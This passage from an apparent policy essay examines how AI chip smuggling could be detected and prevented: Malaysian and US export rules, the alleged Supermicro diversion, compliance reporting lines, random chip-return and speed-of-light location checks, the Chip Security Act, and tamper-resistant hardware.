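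A law in the transit country can let officials there compare a cargo's arrival papers with its departure papers, and the seller in the first country does not control both sets. In 2003 somebody in Dubai reportedly labelled the last of SCOPE's centrifuge parts "used machinery", a description that a customs officer could have compared with the Malaysian shipping papers.

However, the resolution depends on governments to enforce it, and a UN committee tracks their progress largely through their own reports. The resolution's ban on acquiring weapons covers only people who act without a state's lawful authority, so it would not have applied to the deal with North Korea if Pakistan's leaders authorised it.

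Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 requires permits to export listed goods or move them through the country, and requires brokers to register. It can also cover unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a weapons use. Under the act, SCOPE might have needed a permit for some of its parts. Its staff might have repeated the oil-and-gas story in good faith, but the application would have given an official a reason to ask about the customer in Dubai before the parts left.

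In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry used the act to require permits for exporting or transshipping American high-performance AI chips. A smuggler who hides the chips won't apply for a permit, but officials can compare the permits with foreign trade records, such as China's figures for server imports from Malaysia.

### The American licence rule of November 2026

The new US rule requires a chip licence for five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion in choosing them. The requirement also covers transfers within each country.

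If Supermicro's customer Company-1 is the Thai firm OBON, as Bloomberg's sources say, the new rule would subject its orders to BIS review. The application might repeat the false statements that allegedly deceived Supermicro's compliance team, but BIS could compare it with intelligence reports and other sellers' applications for the same customer.

BIS could also ask the local electricity company, which has no stake in the sale, whether the customer's connection is large enough to run the servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running the 2,107 units reported after the August 2025 audit would have taken roughly 21 megawatts, before cooling. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases, but he would have needed another accomplice to get false confirmation from the electricity company.

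The rule exempts sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies, although the exporter must report these sales. This spares large American cloud companies from applying for each shipment. It could also encourage smugglers to set up American front companies. How easily they could do so depends on how strictly BIS checks which buyers qualify.

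The rule's remote-access provision depends more on the seller's honesty. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H100s. A seller who knows about a Chinese customer can claim ignorance, and BIS must then find evidence that the claim is false. The licence requirement for the five countries applies regardless of what the seller knows.

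The rule could still affect honest data centres. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS will have to find any that don't apply for one.

### Who can stop a sale inside the company

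The person a compliance officer reports to can decide whether doubts like those of Supermicro's compliance team stop a sale.

Supermicro's board adopted all the recommendations its independent directors made after their 2026 inquiry. The company had already carried out some of them after an internal review overseen by its general counsel and chief compliance officer, and the independent directors will oversee the rest. The announcement doesn't include the recommendations or the chief compliance officer's reporting line, so outsiders can't tell whether a senior salesman could still press the compliance team to release a shipment.

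On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that its new compliance officer would report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Huang told senators that the company had also created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and that the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He is moving the chief security officer to report directly to him.

Reporting to the chief executive protects a compliance officer from a sales manager, but it helps less if the concern involves the chief executive. Senators, for example, were questioning Huang about his own relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Reporting to the whole board has a similar weakness because the concern may involve a director, and Liaw sat on Supermicro's board. A compliance officer is better protected in either case if they can speak to independent directors in private and hold a shipment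 without a sales executive's consent.

A new reporting line doesn't give the company any more information about the customer. The vice president of global intelligence could do more to uncover a false buyer if the job includes collecting information from outside the sales team.

### Checking the chips instead of the papers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The table gives the paper's effectiveness ratings and shows where the main facts would come from.

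| Check | Rating | Main source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Exporter, carriers and consignee |
| On-site inspection | High | Inspector, partly using the company's records |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Cameras at the buyer's site |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Buyer's staff, following the auditor's instructions |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | The chip itself |
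| Location check by reply time | High | The chip and the speed of light |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Company registers and other public records |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Exporter's files |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | Buyer's statement and public records |
| Audits of cloud computing capacity | Medium | Cloud company's records |

The three checks with a high rating all involve the chips themselves, but an inspection can depend heavily on what the company provides. BIS's own records show how many chips a customer has received over time, which may differ from how many are on site now. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for BIS.

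Based on the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors test whether the machines work, examine the labels for tampering, and compare each representative's credentials with a list the company sent in advance. The credential check might not have exposed Sun, because a dishonest company could put a false name on its list. Calling the law firm would have been more likely to expose Sun.

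A more reliable test is to switch on a sample of the servers and verify the chips' identities cryptographically. A replica with a copied serial number couldn't pass this test.

With random return requests, BIS could check whether an owner still has its chips without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and ask the owner to send those chips to an American embassy or another approved office within 24 to 48 hours. If half of the owner's chips were missing, asking for three would give BIS an 87.5 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If a tenth were missing, BIS would need to ask for 22 to have a 90 percent chance. BIS has to choose the chips, because an owner could choose only ones it still had.

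The burden on an honest data centre should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which engineers replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, so data centres already know how to remove and replace chips. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip with a swapped serial number. Meeting the deadline would not be perfect proof of honesty, since a smuggler might fly a few chips back in time.

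Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack. Even genuine video shows only the site the company has declared. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It later began using a wider range of information about each country.

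Private auditors could carry out many of these checks, although BIS has no system for accrediting them. Such a system should prevent an exporter from choosing an auditor who wants to keep the exporter as a client. Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor inside Supermicro, and an exporter could also look for one outside the company.

### How a chip can show where it is

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies each one. A location check uses this key together with the speed of light:

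1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server compares the signature with the manufacturer's record for that chip. The number is different each time, so a recording of an earlier reply won't work.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be.

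Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending its message. The signal can have travelled at most 600 km in total, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there.

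Real replies take longer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. The Hong Kong reply would take about 26 milliseconds in a straight fibre. A slow reply could therefore come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network. A buyer can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the rule should treat a slow reply as a failure that the buyer has to explain.

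Some systems try to estimate a chip's actual position rather than a maximum distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several servers could each estimate the distance and combine the results, or use past measurements to find the most likely region. These methods can give a smaller area, but they depend on assumptions about the network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast line could make a chip seem closer than it is. This can distort an estimate based on typical network speeds, but not a maximum distance calculated from the speed of light.

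### What a location check leaves unknown

A valid 2-millisecond reply shows that a device holding the chip's key was within 300 km of the landmark server at that moment. In the Singapore example, that area also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The check can rule out China, but it can't show which company's building the chip is in. It works only if nobody has copied the key or taken control of the server.

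A chip's reply to a location check does not identify its user. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a prohibited Chinese laboratory, the chips will pass every location check. An official would need customer records, payment records or evidence about the computing work to discover the laboratory, and the cloud company may supply most of that evidence.

The method also works only after the chips are installed and connected to a network, so a chip in transit or in a warehouse cannot reply. Company-1 allegedly showed auditors boxed replicas, so it could have said that the servers were waiting for installation. The replicas could never have replied, and a deadline for the first reply would have made that excuse harder to sustain.

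Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Estimates of how soon it could work widely have shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated its feasibility as high and estimated two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald list it among the checks possible in about a year.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

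In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed it to help prevent smuggling.

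Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence as optional software. An honest customer might install it to manage its machines or to reassure Nvidia, but a smuggler has no reason to. If Nvidia required it as a condition of sale, a customer's refusal to install it or a chip's failure to report would at least give the company a reason to investigate.

The Chip Security Act would let the US government require some form of check. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Supporters then sought to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection to that move in July. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures, according to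 a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bill had not become law by then.

The bill's effect on a dishonest seller would depend on how the Commerce Department applied it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. An attestation is another signed statement, so it would have most of the weaknesses of an end-use statement. But the bill calls for "reliable verification", which may stop the department from accepting attestations alone.

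The blogger Laiba Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects to the inspection option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) because the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. In the Supermicro case, Sun and others allegedly changed the labels on the eve of the BIS visit, which a surprise inspection would have made much harder. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, since the department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

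The industry's main public objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own work on location software make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though nobody has tested the method against determined smugglers on a large scale.

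The security objection is stronger against remote off switches than against location checks. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers something to attack. A chip can answer a location challenge without a remote off switch, but it still needs secure software to do so, and a flaw in that software could expose the customer's machine.

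Customers may also worry about privacy. A signal that places a chip within 300 km of Singapore gives the manufacturer little more information than the export papers should, but software that reports how busy each chip is could reveal much more about the customer's business. Sending only the signed reply and the time could reduce this risk.

Cost seems a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the highest annual figure is less than 3 percent of the lowest value prosecutors give for the diverted Supermicro servers. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating failed checks.

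### Tamper-resistant hardware and the people behind it

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules as well as respond to queries. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that would act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action met a set of rules. The hardware would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. They aimed to control very powerful AI systems, but similar hardware could be designed not to run in a prohibited country.

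More recent proposals include the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor controls what a chip may do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could add location checks to an existing FlexHEG in less than a year. The paper also argues that a strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could control the chips remotely and trust that nobody had tampered with them.

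That argument works better for some rules than for others. A secure chip could limit the size of a computing job wherever the chip was. But if a rule depends on who the customer is, somebody has to enter which customers are allowed, and a pass-through company could still get permission under its own name. The mathematical proof that Tegmark and Omohundro want would show that the hardware follows its rules, but it wouldn't show that the information people enter is true.

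The hardware may also take time to arrive. The same 2025 paper says that H100s appear to have protection against loading older, less secure software, but that this protection probably isn't strong enough, so new chips could be needed. New chips would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have taken into China.

Even a very secure chip would depend on people in trusted jobs. Someone at the manufacturer has to put the secret key into each chip without keeping a copy. Others have to protect the keys used to approve software updates, and have to cancel a chip's key if it leaks. If a clerk registers a chip to the wrong company, the chip's genuine reply will support a false record. Inspectors still have to open some machines, because seals and sensors can fail.

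The people who manage the keys, keep the register and inspect the sites would be insiders too, and smugglers could try to bribe them. They would be far fewer than the salespeople, brokers and forwarders, so companies and governments could vet them more closely, but one corrupt key manager might do more damage than one corrupt salesman. Dividing the jobs between organisations would reduce that risk, because a dishonest seller would need help from several of them. For example, the manufacturer could hold the keys, BIS could keep the register, and an auditor chosen by neither the buyer nor the seller could visit the site.
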